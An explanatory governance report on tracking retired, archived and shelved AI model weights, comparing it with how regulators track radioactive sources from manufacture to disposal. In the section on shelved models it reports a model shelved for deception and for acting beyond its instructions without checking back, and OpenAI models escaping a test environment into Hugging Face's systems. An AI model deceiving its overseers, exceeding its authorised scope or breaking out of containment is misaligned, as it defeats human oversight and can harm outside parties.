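# Tracking retired, archived and abandoned AI model weights, with lessons from radioactive sources

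## Model weights, checkpoints and radioactive sources: the basic concepts

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns during training. Together with the code to run them, they make up the trained model. They are stored in ordinary computer files, which anyone with access can copy. A developer that keeps training new models accumulates weight files that its main business no longer needs. Some belong to retired models, which the developer no longer offers to users, and laboratories have begun to adopt policies for these. Others belong to models that were never released to the public, or were saved partway through training.

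There is no agreement in AI governance on how to inventory, guard and eventually dispose of retired, archived and abandoned model weights. Proposals include keeping them in custody, destroying them, publishing them, and entering them in a register overseen by a regulator. There is little direct experience to draw on, but radioactive sources are a helpful comparison. Governments have tried for decades, and often failed, to keep track of these small, durable, dangerous objects whose owners lose interest in them. The analogy is imperfect, mainly because weights can be copied and do not decay.

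### What it takes to run a model

Engineers also call weights parameters, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them. A file of weights does nothing by itself. According to *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026), running a model on any input requires the complete weights, the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into the units the model processes), a full account of the architecture (the arrangement of layers into which the numbers fit) and enough code to do the computation. In a study of how to protect weights from theft, the research organisation RAND (2024) lists only two things a thief would need besides the weights: computing power and the architecture, which the thief might work out from the structure of the weights. A custodian (the organisation answerable for a stored set of weights) has less reason to rely on working out the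 architecture later. If it means to run an old model again, it should keep the account of the architecture, the tokenizer and the code with the weights.

Running a model takes far less hardware than training it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) estimates that training a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, the processors used for AI, while running it takes a single cluster of a few GPUs. People who could never have trained a model can therefore still use an old file of its weights.

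Some things that shape a model's behaviour lie outside the weights. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) excludes the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and any database the system searches for text from its definition of the model. A custodian who restores only the weights may therefore get something that behaves differently from the original product.

### The kinds of stored file

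A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one moment, either during training (an intermediate checkpoint) or after it. The long first phase of training produces a base model, which continues text but has had little or no training in following instructions. Further training turns the base model into the version most people use. Developers sometimes release several of these checkpoints. Meta published two Llama 4 models, each as base and instruction-tuned checkpoints. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) records that Meta also published a compressed version of the tuned weights for the larger model.

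Testing can produce model versions that an inventory of released products would miss. An evaluator who wants to know what a model could do if misused needs a version without refusals, either because the developer never trained it to refuse or because someone has since trained the refusals out. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that worst-case assessment of downloadable models requires studying them after malicious fine-tuning, but that this is uncommon in practice. Where such a version exists, it has roughly the same abilities as the released model without the refusals.

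A derivative is a model made by altering another model's weights. Fine-tuning trains the model further on narrower data, and compression stores each weight with fewer bits. Some fine-tuning leaves the original weights unchanged and puts the changes in an adapter, a small extra set of parameters. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* treats the status of adapters as arguable. They complicate a stocktake because an adapter cannot run without its base model, and neither file alone contains the model they form together.

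Intermediate checkpoints can also be starting points for other models. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) describes a family that grew from 2 billion to 120 billion parameters, with each model starting from the trained checkpoint of the one before. Training of the largest model continued to step 5,184, but the public release came from the file saved at step 5,161, so the last checkpoint and the released model were different files.

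### How big the files are, and why there are so many

The storage a model needs is the number of parameters times the bytes used for each. The largest model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of its Llama 3 family, has 405 billion parameters. At the usual 16 bits, or 2 bytes, each:

405,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 810,000,000,000 bytes = 810 GB

The weights of Llama 3.1 405B fit on an ordinary one-terabyte drive. Meta trained the model on up to 16,000 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each, and eleven of those GPUs could hold the finished weights, not counting working memory. Compression makes the file smaller. An 8-bit derivative from the chipmaker AMD, *Meta-Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct-fp8-quark-vllm*, takes up 410 GB. A 4-bit derivative on Hugging Face, a public model repository, should take up a little over 200 GB, since it stores most of the numbers in 4 bits instead of 16.

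Size is only a loose guide to a model's identity, because models with different weights can be the same size. The table of open models in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) lists both Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and DeepSeek's derivative of a 70-billion-parameter Llama at 131.4 GiB (a GiB is about 7 per cent more than a GB).

A checkpoint saved for resuming training is several times larger than the weights because it also holds the state of the optimiser, the procedure that decides how far to move every weight after each batch of data. Adam, a common optimiser, keeps two running averages per parameter, one of the gradient, which gives the direction and steepness of the error, and one of the gradient squared. Each average takes 4 bytes. Training also keeps a 4-byte master copy of every weight for precision, which brings the total to 12 bytes per parameter. *TierCheck*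 (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a total of 14 because it includes the 2-byte working copy of each weight. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the working copy because the software it describes rebuilds that copy on loading. It also reports a measured checkpoint size of 1,863 GiB for a 166.7-billion-parameter model, about six times the size of the model's 16-bit weights.

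Applied to a model of 405 billion parameters, these rules give the following.

| What the file holds | Bytes per parameter | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Weights at 8 bits | 1 | 405 GB |
| Weights at 16 bits | 2 | 810 GB |
| Training checkpoint as Tao and colleagues save it | 12 | 4,860 GB |
| Training checkpoint as Han and colleagues count it | 14 | 5,670 GB |

Running the model does not require the optimiser state, though *DataStates-LLM* (2026) calls it essential for restarting training. A training checkpoint also contains a master copy of the weights, which is enough to rebuild the working weights, so a developer that deletes the release file but keeps one training checkpoint still has the model.

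Checkpoints pile up because hardware fails. Han and colleagues report that 466 interruptions, 419 of them unexpected, stopped Llama 3 training over 54 days. That is more than eight a day, and each one loses the work done since the last save. Developers therefore typically save every few hundred training steps, according to *BitSnap* (2025). Many of these saves are short-lived, but researchers keep others to study how a model learns. For *SwaFlow* (2026), researchers saved a full training state every 20 billion tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word), or 100 states for a run of 2 trillion tokens. They released 386 states across seven models and withheld the rest. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) used 42 states saved across three training stages of one open model family, OLMo 3. A hundred full states of a 405-billion-parameter model would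 fill some 570 terabytes, so a commercial developer has good reason to delete some of them.

Each state consists of many files. Meta's system saved the state of every GPU separately, at 1 MB to 4 GB per GPU. Tao and colleagues note that when the machines are rearranged, the software splits the same numbers differently across files. An inspector would therefore learn almost nothing from counting files. The sensible unit to count is a complete set of files from which someone could rebuild the model.

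Deleting a set of weights also does not always remove the model it held. Anyone can closely recreate one unreleased *SwaFlow* branch by running the released code from an earlier released state, though the copy would not be exact because the random draws would differ. Another branch cannot be recreated this way because its parent state is also unreleased.

### Where copies sit

Weights spread through a developer's systems in the normal course of work, and beyond them. The usual places are these:

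- Training clusters. Many processors hold instances of the weights at once, as Barnett points out. The scheme that Han and colleagues propose also keeps recovery data in each machine's own memory and in that of a neighbouring machine.
- Backups. Training systems write full checkpoints to remote storage, which survives when a whole rack of machines loses power. These copies are the likeliest to outlast the project.
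- Serving clusters. The copies that answer users' requests run on rented processors, in shared data centres and in many regions, and *CloakLM* (2026) observes that they stay unchanged across millions of requests.
- Partner clouds. In October 2023 OpenAI said that it gave unreleased weights to nobody except its partner Microsoft, in a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*.
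- Outside evaluators. OpenAI's statement limited third parties to access over a network interface, which leaves no copy behind. An evaluator who receives the weights themselves becomes one more holder.
- Research and staff machines. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges that so many teams contribute to a model that many people end up with access to its weights.
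- Customers' premises. Fierce Network's *Model weights are the heart of AI's intelligence* lists on-site deployment among the five settings in which RAND wants weights protected.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defence against the most capable states, would allow direct access to model weights only inside isolated enclaves, and would send large transfers between enclaves on encrypted physical media. Each drive used to move weights holds an additional copy until someone wipes it.

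RAND advises gathering all copies of the weights onto a small number of monitored systems, because most other controls depend on it. If one copy is less secure, an attacker can steal that one, however well the others are protected. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

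### In use, dormant, shelved, abandoned

Weights are in use when they run for customers or for the developer's own staff. Dormant weights are stored but idle, and have a known owner. A shelved model is one that its developer trained and then decided not to release. Abandoned weights are those for which no identifiable party now takes responsibility.

Shelving is a decision about a whole model, whereas the other terms describe particular copies, so the categories overlap. A company may run a shelved model internally every day, or researchers may still consult a retired one, while its backup lies dormant. Abandonment depends on the owner and has little to do with age. A file that nobody has opened for five years is dormant rather than abandoned if a working company is responsible for it, while a month-old file in the storage account of a dissolved start-up may already be abandoned.

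Published weights fit the scheme badly because each person who downloads them holds a separate copy, and no one is responsible for all the copies. RAND excludes such models from its study, reasoning that securing specific copies no longer has any value.

### Sealed sources

A sealed source is radioactive material permanently enclosed in a capsule or bonded into a solid. Hospitals use sealed sources to treat tumours and to irradiate blood before transfusion. Manufacturers sterilise medical devices with them, inspectors use them to find hidden defects in structures, and oil companies lower them into boreholes to study the rock. According to the National Academies' *Radioactive Source Uses, Risks, and Control*, most of this work relies on four radioactive isotopes: cobalt-60, caesium-137, iridium-192 and americium-241. The strongest sources can kill a person who handles them without shielding,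 and regulators categorise sources by this danger.

A disused source is one that its owner no longer uses, and does not intend to use, for its authorised purpose. An orphan source is outside regulatory control, either because it was never regulated or because it was abandoned, lost, misplaced or stolen. A legacy source is left over from before current rules, or from a state or firm that no longer exists. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines orphan sources more broadly in *Orphan Sources*, where a source in controlled storage can still be an orphan if nobody can readily identify a responsible party. A disused source can become an orphan after years in storage. Delhi University bought a cobalt-60 irradiator in 1968, stopped using it in 1985 and left it in storage at the chemistry department. In 2010 it was sold at auction and went to a scrap market in the Mayapuri district, where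 workers who did not know what it was took it apart. Seven people received high radiation doses, and one of them died.

### Copying and decay

The Mayapuri irradiator contained sixteen rods, or "pencils", of cobalt. Once the recovery teams had accounted for all sixteen, four intact and the rest in pieces, there were no more to find. Model weights, unlike a radioactive source, can be copied, and copying leaves the original unchanged. Barnett therefore calls the verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem, because even a developer that had erased every copy might be unable to prove it to a rival state. Publication is even harder to undo. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that a closed model can be opened later but an open one cannot be closed again. RAND assumed in 2024 that the size of frontier models makes unauthorised copying easier to notice. Their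 size is some help on a monitored network, but not much against a person with authorised access and a one-terabyte drive.

Radioactive sources also weaken at a known rate. If *T* is the half-life, the activity left after a time *t* is the original activity multiplied by (1/2)^(*t*/*T*). Iridium-192, with a half-life of 74 days, is down to about 3 per cent after a year. Caesium-137 takes 30 years to lose half its activity, and americium-241, with a half-life of 432.7 years, still has 95 per cent after three decades, so decay does little to reduce the danger from some sources within the lifetime of the firm that owns them. Still, the American national register can stop tracking a source once it decays below a set threshold. An intact copy of a model's weights does not change with age. The danger it poses can change only through outside developments, through cheaper processors, stronger rival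 models or better defences, and none of these happens at a fixed rate.

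## What AI laboratories do with retired and shelved models

A laboratory that retires a model has to decide when to stop using it to answer requests and what to do with its files. Companies publish schedules for ending service. Anthropic has also made a public commitment about what it will do with the files, while the other developers of closed models have said very little about theirs.

Serving a model costs far more than storing it, because serving ties up expensive processors while storage takes up only disk space. Anthropic says in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) that the cost of keeping models publicly available rises roughly in proportion to the number it serves. It calls its promise to preserve weights a "small and low-cost first step". A company short of processors therefore has a strong reason to stop serving an old model but little financial reason to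 delete it. Most retired weights probably still exist, but this is an inference from costs, and the companies mostly do not confirm it.

### What "deprecated" and "retired" mean

Business customers usually reach a closed model through an API (application programming interface), a connection over which their software sends requests to the developer's servers. The official terms for retirement refer to this connection. The definitions below come from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the equivalent page at OpenAI, Google's *Gemini deprecations* and Microsoft's guide for customers of its Foundry model catalogue.

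| Company | On the way out | Gone |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Deprecated: still works, but Anthropic no longer recommends it and has set a retirement date | Retired: requests fail |
| OpenAI | Deprecated: OpenAI has announced the retirement, and the model works until its shutdown date | Shutdown: the standard API no longer accepts requests |
| Google | Deprecated: Google has announced that support is ending and a shutdown will follow | Shut down: Google has turned the model off completely |
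| Microsoft | Deprecated: customers' existing installations work, but they cannot create new ones | Retired: existing installations return errors too |

None of these definitions covers the weights. Google's cloud division comes closest by defining a retired version as "permanently deactivated", but the only effects it describes are the loss of access and support. A customer who gets an error message cannot tell whether the weights are in an archive, in use by the company's researchers, or gone.

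### Anthropic

Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, and in 2026 it has mostly stayed close to that minimum. Claude Haiku 3 got exactly 60 days and Claude Opus 4.1 got 61, while Claude Opus 3, which had many devoted users, got just over six months. Anthropic's retirement dates apply only to platforms it operates. Amazon sets its own schedule for Bedrock, and Google does the same for the Claude service it manages on its cloud, so a model can be retired on one platform and still be in use on another.

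The promise about weights dates from 4 November 2025. Anthropic committed itself to preserving the weights of all publicly released models, and of "all models that are deployed for significant internal use moving forward", for at least the lifetime of the company. It gave several reasons, from research to the possible welfare of the models, and said it wanted to be able to make past models available again. The wording leaves a good deal outside:

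- Intermediate checkpoints, including full training states.
- Base models that Anthropic neither released nor used much internally. Releasing a chatbot means releasing the tuned version.
- Versions made for testing, such as a model without refusals, unless staff put them to significant use.
- Internal models that few people used. Anthropic does not define "significant", and it makes the judgement itself.
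- Probably, internal models that had already gone out of use by November 2025, since "moving forward" seems to limit that half of the promise to later ones.

Anthropic could keep all of these as well, but it has not promised to. It also does not mention the tokenizer, the code or the system prompt. It does not say how many copies it will keep or where, and it provides for no outside check that they exist. It promises not to lose certain models but does not say how it will guard them.

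When Anthropic deprecates a model, it creates a kind of archive record. It interviews the model about its development and use, notes any preferences about future models, and keeps the transcripts and its own analysis with the weights. It does not commit to acting on those preferences. In a pilot, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was broadly neutral about its retirement and asked for a standard interview process, which Anthropic then developed. An inventory would need different information (which files exist, where they are, and who has access), but staff could conveniently collect it at the same step, since they must already open a file on every deprecated model.

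Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full process, and it retired on 5 January 2026. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic says it is keeping the model available to all paying users of its chat service, and through the API to those who apply. It also gave the model a newsletter for weekly essays, which staff review and post, for at least three months. Anthropic chose Opus 3 because users and researchers were especially attached to it, and does not commit to doing the same for other models. Under Anthropic's own definition, requests to a retired model fail, so Opus 3 is an exception. An inventory that recorded every retired model as dormant would be wrong about Opus 3, because its weights were still in use.

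### OpenAI

OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, at least three months for specialised variants and image generators, and as little as two weeks for previews, unless safety or legal compliance requires it to act sooner. Under its 2026 schedule, it retired most of the models that made the company famous. The summer dates below come from an OpenAI email that a user posted on the company's developer forum as *Deprecation notice*. The September and October dates come from *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026), a reading of OpenAI's list by the technology blog Digital Matters, and the later dates come from OpenAI's own page.

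| Shutdown date | Models |
|---|---|
| 23 July 2026 | Preview models for audio, search and operating a computer |
| 24 September 2026 | The Sora 2 video models |
| 28 September 2026 | Two GPT-3.5 Turbo models, babbage-002 and davinci-002 |
| 23 October 2026 | GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, the last GPT-3.5 Turbo, o1, o3-mini, o4-mini and the first GPT-4o version, among others |
| 11 December 2026 | GPT-5 and o3 |
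| 14 January 2027 | The remaining GPT-4o text versions and GPT-4.1 |

The last row got three months' notice, half the minimum for generally available models, if that is how OpenAI classes them.

No single retirement date describes what happened to GPT-4o. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025 without warning and, TIME reported, quickly restored it after a backlash from users. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, with fifteen days' notice, when only 0.1 per cent of daily users still chose it, according to Tech Digest. Business customers and software developers could still use it through the API, where one version shut down in October and the others follow in January.

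OpenAI shuts down customers' fine-tuned models on the same schedule as the base model, and six of the seventeen entries that Digital Matters lists for 23 October were fine-tuned models. From 6 January 2027 no customer will be able to start new training on OpenAI's self-service platform, so anyone who wants to rebuild a lost fine-tuned model on a newer base has to do it before then. OpenAI's deprecation page does not cover what happens to the fine-tuned weights.

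It does not cover the base models' weights either, but two signs suggest that OpenAI keeps at least some of them. OpenAI tells developers that in some cases they may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date, which requires the weights. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also said on a livestream in autumn 2025 that the company might one day share a copy of GPT-4 as a "museum artifact", as TIME reported. His remark is weak evidence of a policy, because he said "might" and GPT-4 was not yet fully retired. ChatGPT no longer offered it, but OpenAI went on serving a version through the API for about another year.

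### Google and xAI

Google's notice periods vary widely. In its Gemini API release notes, Google announced on 18 February 2026 that it would shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash, and it did so on 1 June. It gave eleven days' notice for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. On 8 October it deprecated Gemini 3.7 Flash, which it had launched eight weeks earlier, and began redirecting requests to a newer model the same day. In September Google had said that the Gemini 2.5 models were not deprecated and would run until further notice. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's announcements, Google deprecated 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash on 2 November and redirected requests for them from 1 December. Google also plans to redirect requests for Gemini 4 Argon, which it introduced in October as its most capable model, on 15 December, nine weeks after its introduction.

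A redirected request gets an answer from a different model under the old name. xAI, the developer of Grok, also redirected requests for eight models on 15 May 2026, after giving customers about nine days' warning. In *Grok Model Retirement on May 15, 2026*, it told customers that their code would keep working, but that most of the old names would lead to Grok 4.3, at Grok 4.3's prices. The API is therefore nearly useless as evidence of which weights a company is running, because a name that still responds may lead only to a successor, and a model whose name returns an error may still be in daily use inside the company.

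A partner can also keep offering a model after its developer has retired it. Oracle's *xAI Grok 4 (Deprecated)* gives 15 August 2026 as the retirement date for Grok 4 on Oracle's cloud, three months after xAI's date. The weights were presumably in use somewhere throughout those three months, whether Oracle held its own copy or passed requests to someone else's servers.

Neither Google nor xAI mentions the weights in these notices. Customers learn which model to switch to, what it costs and which settings to change.

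### DeepSeek and Meta

DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, decides case by case how much notice to give before retiring a model. Its *Change Log* shows that it gave three months' notice before discontinuing two old API names in July 2026, but retired V4 Flash on 10 September, the day its successor launched. One experimental model lasted less than three weeks. DeepSeek changed its plan for V4 Pro because of user demand and decided to keep serving it beyond 14 September. The API names are again a poor guide to the weights, since "deepseek-chat" led to at least seven different models in turn between December 2024 and April 2026.

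Retirement has less effect on a DeepSeek model whose weights are public, because other companies can keep running it. The hosting firm Baseten ended its shared service for DeepSeek V3.1 in June 2026. Its *Model API deprecation notice (DeepSeek v3.1, MiniMax M2.5)* invited customers who wanted to keep "the previous weights" to ask for a dedicated installation. (Baseten calls a model "deprecated" when it has stopped responding, which OpenAI would call "shut down".) V3.1 can survive without any promise from DeepSeek, and DeepSeek could not delete the copies that others hold.

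Meta can stop distributing the Llama models it has published, but it cannot recall the copies that others have downloaded. It is unclear how Meta treats models it has never published.

### Shelved models

Companies have to tell customers when a released model is going away, because customers depend on it. A shelved model has no outside users, and the public often does not know that it exists. GPT-6.1 Astra is an exception. OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release the model, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar,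 2026) reports that OpenAI had expected the model to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help.

OpenAI does not appear to have said what became of the weights. After cancelling the launch, it may have deleted them, archived them, kept using them for research or trained them further into another model. The version number does not show which, because OpenAI released other models in the 6.1 series and now recommends GPT-6.1 Sol as the replacement for GPT-5.

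Any general rule would probably be in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published on 28 May to explain how the company's practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. According to the framework, OpenAI encrypts unreleased weights in storage and in transit, monitors them continuously, logs access in detail, and uses controls such as requiring more than one person's approval. It also restricts who can reach the weights through internal interfaces, screens staff and contractors, and brings in outside assessors to test the controls. The framework's definition of systemic risk includes severe harm from storing a frontier model, as well as from developing or using one.

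OpenAI's framework contains no inventory of models or copies, no procedure for retiring a model and no rule on deletion. If a model's remaining risk is too high, OpenAI does not deploy it unless further safeguards reduce the risk, and the framework sets out no further steps. The risk assessments apply to models that OpenAI has deployed externally and, in some cases, internally. The six-monthly check on whether a model's risk report needs updating applies only to the most capable models, so an older model is no longer covered once better ones arrive. It is also unclear whether the protections for "unreleased model weights" extend to a retired product like GPT-4. They do if the phrase means weights that OpenAI has never published, but not if it means models that it has never launched. OpenAI may well keep a careful internal inventory, but the framework does not commit it to doing so.

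In 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Fortune (2026) reported that an unreleased model, which OpenAI has not publicly named, played a key role in the attack, and that OpenAI had since "deactivated" it. Deactivation could mean anything from switching off the servers to erasing every copy. Investigators may want to keep the model to study it, while security staff may want it erased.

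OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' abilities. Anthropic's preservation commitment applies to unreleased models if its staff make significant use of them, with no exception for dangerous ones. Read literally, it would oblige Anthropic to keep, for as long as the company lasts, the weights of a model it had used heavily and then judged too dangerous to release. The commitment does not cover a model shelved before anyone used it much, so Anthropic is free to delete such a model. OpenAI has made no public promise to keep or destroy either kind of model.

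## How radioactive sources are tracked from manufacture to disposal

Governments try to track where strong radioactive sources are and who can reach them. Each source should have a licensed holder and an entry in official records from the day it leaves the factory until it reaches a disposal site, but registers contain errors and some owners go bankrupt. When an AI company announces that it has retired a model, outsiders can't tell from the notice where the weights are or who can reach them. Anyone designing a register of model weights would face many of the same choices as governments do with radioactive sources, starting with which models are dangerous enough to include.

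### The international Code of Conduct

The common standard is the Code of Conduct on the Safety and Security of Radioactive Sources, which the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) approved in September 2003. Under the Code, every state should have a regulator with the power to license and inspect, and a national register that lists at least the sources in Categories 1 and 2, the most dangerous of five categories. The rest of the Code also applies to Category 3.

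The Code is not legally binding. A government expresses its support by writing to the IAEA's Director General. The IAEA's status list, last updated in August 2025, shows that 153 states have done so, while an earlier IAEA meeting report gave 137. Countries meet every three years to report on their progress, but the Code gives nobody the power to penalise a government that keeps no register.

Two other non-binding documents add detail to parts of the Code. One is the guidance on imports and exports, which dates from 2004 and which the IAEA revised in 2011. Under this guidance, the exporting state should check that the recipient has a licence before a strong source is exported. For Category 1 sources, it should also get the importing state's consent.

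The *Guidance on the Management of Disused Radioactive Sources*, which the board approved in September 2017, covers sources that are no longer in use, when owners tend to lose interest in them. An owner can pass a disused source on for reuse or recycling, return it to the supplier, store it or send it for disposal. Under the guidance, storage is temporary, and a source that nobody can reuse or take back should go to disposal. Users should plan and budget for this before they acquire the source, when the regulator can still refuse a licence. The equivalent for an AI laboratory would be to write a retirement plan before training starts.

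### The five categories

The categories rank sources by the ratio A/D. A is the source's activity, the number of atoms that decay each second, which regulators usually give in terabecquerels (TBq), or trillions of decays per second. D is the activity at which an uncontrolled source of that isotope could kill or permanently injure someone.

The IAEA calculated D from two kinds of accident. Someone might carry an intact source in a pocket or spend time near it without shielding, or a fire or explosion might scatter the material so that people breathe it in or swallow it. Whichever accident needs less activity to cause severe injury sets the D value. For caesium-137 that value is 0.1 TBq, which gives these limits:

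| Category | A/D | Activity of a caesium-137 source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 or more | 100 TBq or more |
| 2 | 10 to under 1,000 | 1 to under 100 TBq |
| 3 | 1 to under 10 | 0.1 to under 1 TBq |
| 4 | 0.01 to under 1 | 0.001 to under 0.1 TBq |
| 5 | Under 0.01, but above the level exempt from regulation | Under 0.001 TBq |

The caesium source in a fatal accident at Goiânia, Brazil, in 1987 had an activity of about 50.9 TBq:

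A/D = 50.9 TBq ÷ 0.1 TBq = 509

That makes it a Category 2 source. With a half-life of about 30 years, it would take some 170 years to decay to 1 TBq, the lower limit of that category. An iridium-192 source of 3.7 TBq, a common size for the portable devices that inspectors use to find flaws in welds, also starts in Category 2, because its D value is 0.08 TBq and its ratio is about 46. But it drops into Category 3 in less than six months.

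When sources are kept together, their ratios are added. A caesium source of 0.9 TBq has a ratio of 9 and belongs to Category 3, but two of them in one storeroom have a combined ratio of 18, which puts them in Category 2. A register that lists only individual sources above the Category 2 limit would omit both.

D measures injury to people but not the cost of evacuating and cleaning up a contaminated area. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, recommended that the NRC consider both these costs and deaths during evacuations. The NRC's *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Actions to Address Priority Open U.S. Government Accountability*, a written reply to GAO, reaffirms the commission's policy of judging sources by their effects on health.

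Model weights have no agreed equivalent of the D value. A regulator could easily rank models by parameter count or by the computing power used in training, but neither figure gives the point at which an uncontrolled copy could do serious harm.

### From licence to delivery

An American hospital that wants a 50.9 TBq caesium source for a machine that irradiates blood needs a licence from the NRC or, more often, from its own state. States that have taken over this work from the NRC are called Agreement States. Indiana became the 41st on 30 September 2026 and took charge of 213 licences (gHale, 2026, *Indiana Gains Oversight of Radioactive Materials*).

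If the regulator does not know the applicant, an official has to visit in person and ask about security before issuing the licence. The NRC tightened its guidance on these visits in 2019, after investigators had obtained a licence for a fictitious company that had only vacant rented space. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016) describes the operation.

The manufacturer has to give the hospital's source a unique serial number, and then makes the first entry in the National Source Tracking System, the NRC's register of Category 1 and 2 sources. The NRC set up the register in a November 2006 rule, under a 2005 law. The rule (Federal Register, 2006) required licensees to start reporting in November 2007. A later rule (NRC, 2007) moved the date to 31 January 2009, so full reporting began more than two years after the first rule.

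Licensees must report five kinds of event under *Reports of transactions involving nationally tracked sources*, a current rule in the electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR).

| Event | Who reports it | Main details, besides what identifies the source |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Manufacturer | Material, initial activity, date of manufacture |
| Transfer | Sender | Recipient's name, address and licence number; shipping date and expected arrival |
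| Receipt | Recipient | Sender's name, address and licence number; date of receipt |
| Disassembly | Licensee that takes the source apart | Material, activity, date |
| Disposal | Licensee that disposes of it | Waste manifest number, container, date and method |

Each report is due by the close of the next business day. Licensees can file online, by fax, by post or by telephone with a written follow-up. When reporting a transfer, receipt or disassembly, they can give other uniquely identifying information if the source's serial number is not available.

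Before shipping, the manufacturer must check that the hospital's licence covers the type, form and quantity of material being sent. For Category 1 and 2 sources, it must do this through the NRC's License Verification System or with the authority that issued the licence. After delivery, the register should contain a report of the shipment from both the manufacturer and the hospital. If the hospital never reports the source's arrival, the regulator can see that it is overdue and who sent it.

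This double reporting would work less well for weights, because a laboratory that sends a file usually keeps the original, and staff also make copies that never leave the laboratory. A register of weights would therefore need to cover at least one more event, copying. It would also need a rule on which copies to report, because few laboratories could report every short-lived copy on a training cluster by the next business day.

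### In use and in storage

Once the source is in the hospital, security rules apply as well as the tracking rule. The security rules, set out in the NRC's *10 CFR Part 37*, date from 2013 and cover Category 1 and 2 quantities, with limits taken from the IAEA Code. The NRC's *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2* (2026) puts the number of such quantities in the United States at about 80,000. Holders of Category 2 material must confirm every week that it is still there, through means such as a physical check, a tamper-indicating device or ordinary use. Holders of Category 1 material must be able to detect any attempted unauthorised removal immediately. NRC or state inspectors visit licensees to check that they comply.

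Every January the hospital also reconciles its inventory by comparing the sources it holds with its entries in the tracking system. It files any missing or corrected reports and confirms by 31 January that the data are right. During the rest of the year, it must correct an error or report a missed transaction within five business days of discovering it. A mistake made in February can therefore stay in the register until the following January if nobody notices it. The hospital does the reconciliation itself, so the value of the check depends on whether staff look at the actual sources or just at their own records.

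The register is better at tracking sources that move than sources that stay in place. According to the National Academies, about 97 per cent of transactions in Category 1 and 2 sources involve iridium-192, because users have to replace those sources every three to four months. In 2020, however, cobalt-60 made up 93 per cent of the Category 1 sources on the register and 85 per cent of the Category 2 sources. A source that stays in one building for twenty years may produce no transaction reports between its arrival and its removal, which leaves the yearly reconciliation as the only routine update to its entry.

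The five reportable events do not include the end of a source's use. If the hospital replaces its caesium irradiator with an X-ray machine and moves the irradiator to a basement, it has nothing to report to the tracking system. The register still lists the right owner, but regulators cannot tell from it that the owner no longer needs the source. A register of model weights that copied these five events would have the same gap, because a company can retire a model without moving any of its files.

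American rules limit how long some users can keep unused equipment. A general licence lets a firm own certain measuring devices without applying for an individual licence. The firm can keep an unused device for up to two years, or longer if it holds the device on standby and inventories it every quarter. If a source has no disposal route yet, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepts long-term storage by the licensee.

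### Return and disposal

If the supplier takes the hospital's source back, the tracking system records an ordinary transfer, reported by both the hospital and the supplier. If the source goes for burial, the waste transfer report links its serial number to a waste manifest and a container. The disposal report completes the source's entry by identifying the same manifest and container and giving the date and method of disposal. Investigators could later use the two reports to work out where the source went.

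Some owners have nowhere to send a source. The NRC acknowledges that certain sources from oil and gas exploration are too radioactive for commercial low-level waste sites. Americium-241 of foreign origin has no permanent disposal route in the United States, although a federal task force's recommendation on disposal has been open since 2010. GAO asked the NRC to help arrange more secure long-term storage for this material. The NRC replied that its rules already provide for safe storage by licensees and that the Department of Energy is mainly responsible for a permanent solution. The department also runs a programme to recover unwanted sources.

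Deleting a file costs much less than burying caesium but is harder to prove. A waste manifest records that a particular object arrived at a particular place, and an inspector can in principle check the container.

### The European rules

In the European Union, the main law is Council Directive 2013/59/Euratom. Unlike the IAEA Code, it binds governments, which had until February 2018 to write it into national law. It replaced a 2003 directive specifically on high-activity sealed sources and orphan sources.

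The 2013 directive classes a sealed source as high-activity if its activity reaches a listed limit for its isotope. For common isotopes, those limits match the IAEA's D values, so Europe's strictest rules start at Category 3, while US tracking starts at Category 2. A caesium source of 0.5 TBq, five times the D value, counts as high-activity in France but does not appear in the US register.

| | United States | European Union |
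|---|---|---|
| Sources covered | Categories 1 and 2 | Categories 1 to 3 |
| Register | One national system | Separate records kept by each country's regulator |
| Deadline for reports | Close of the next business day | "Without undue delay" for new and closed records |
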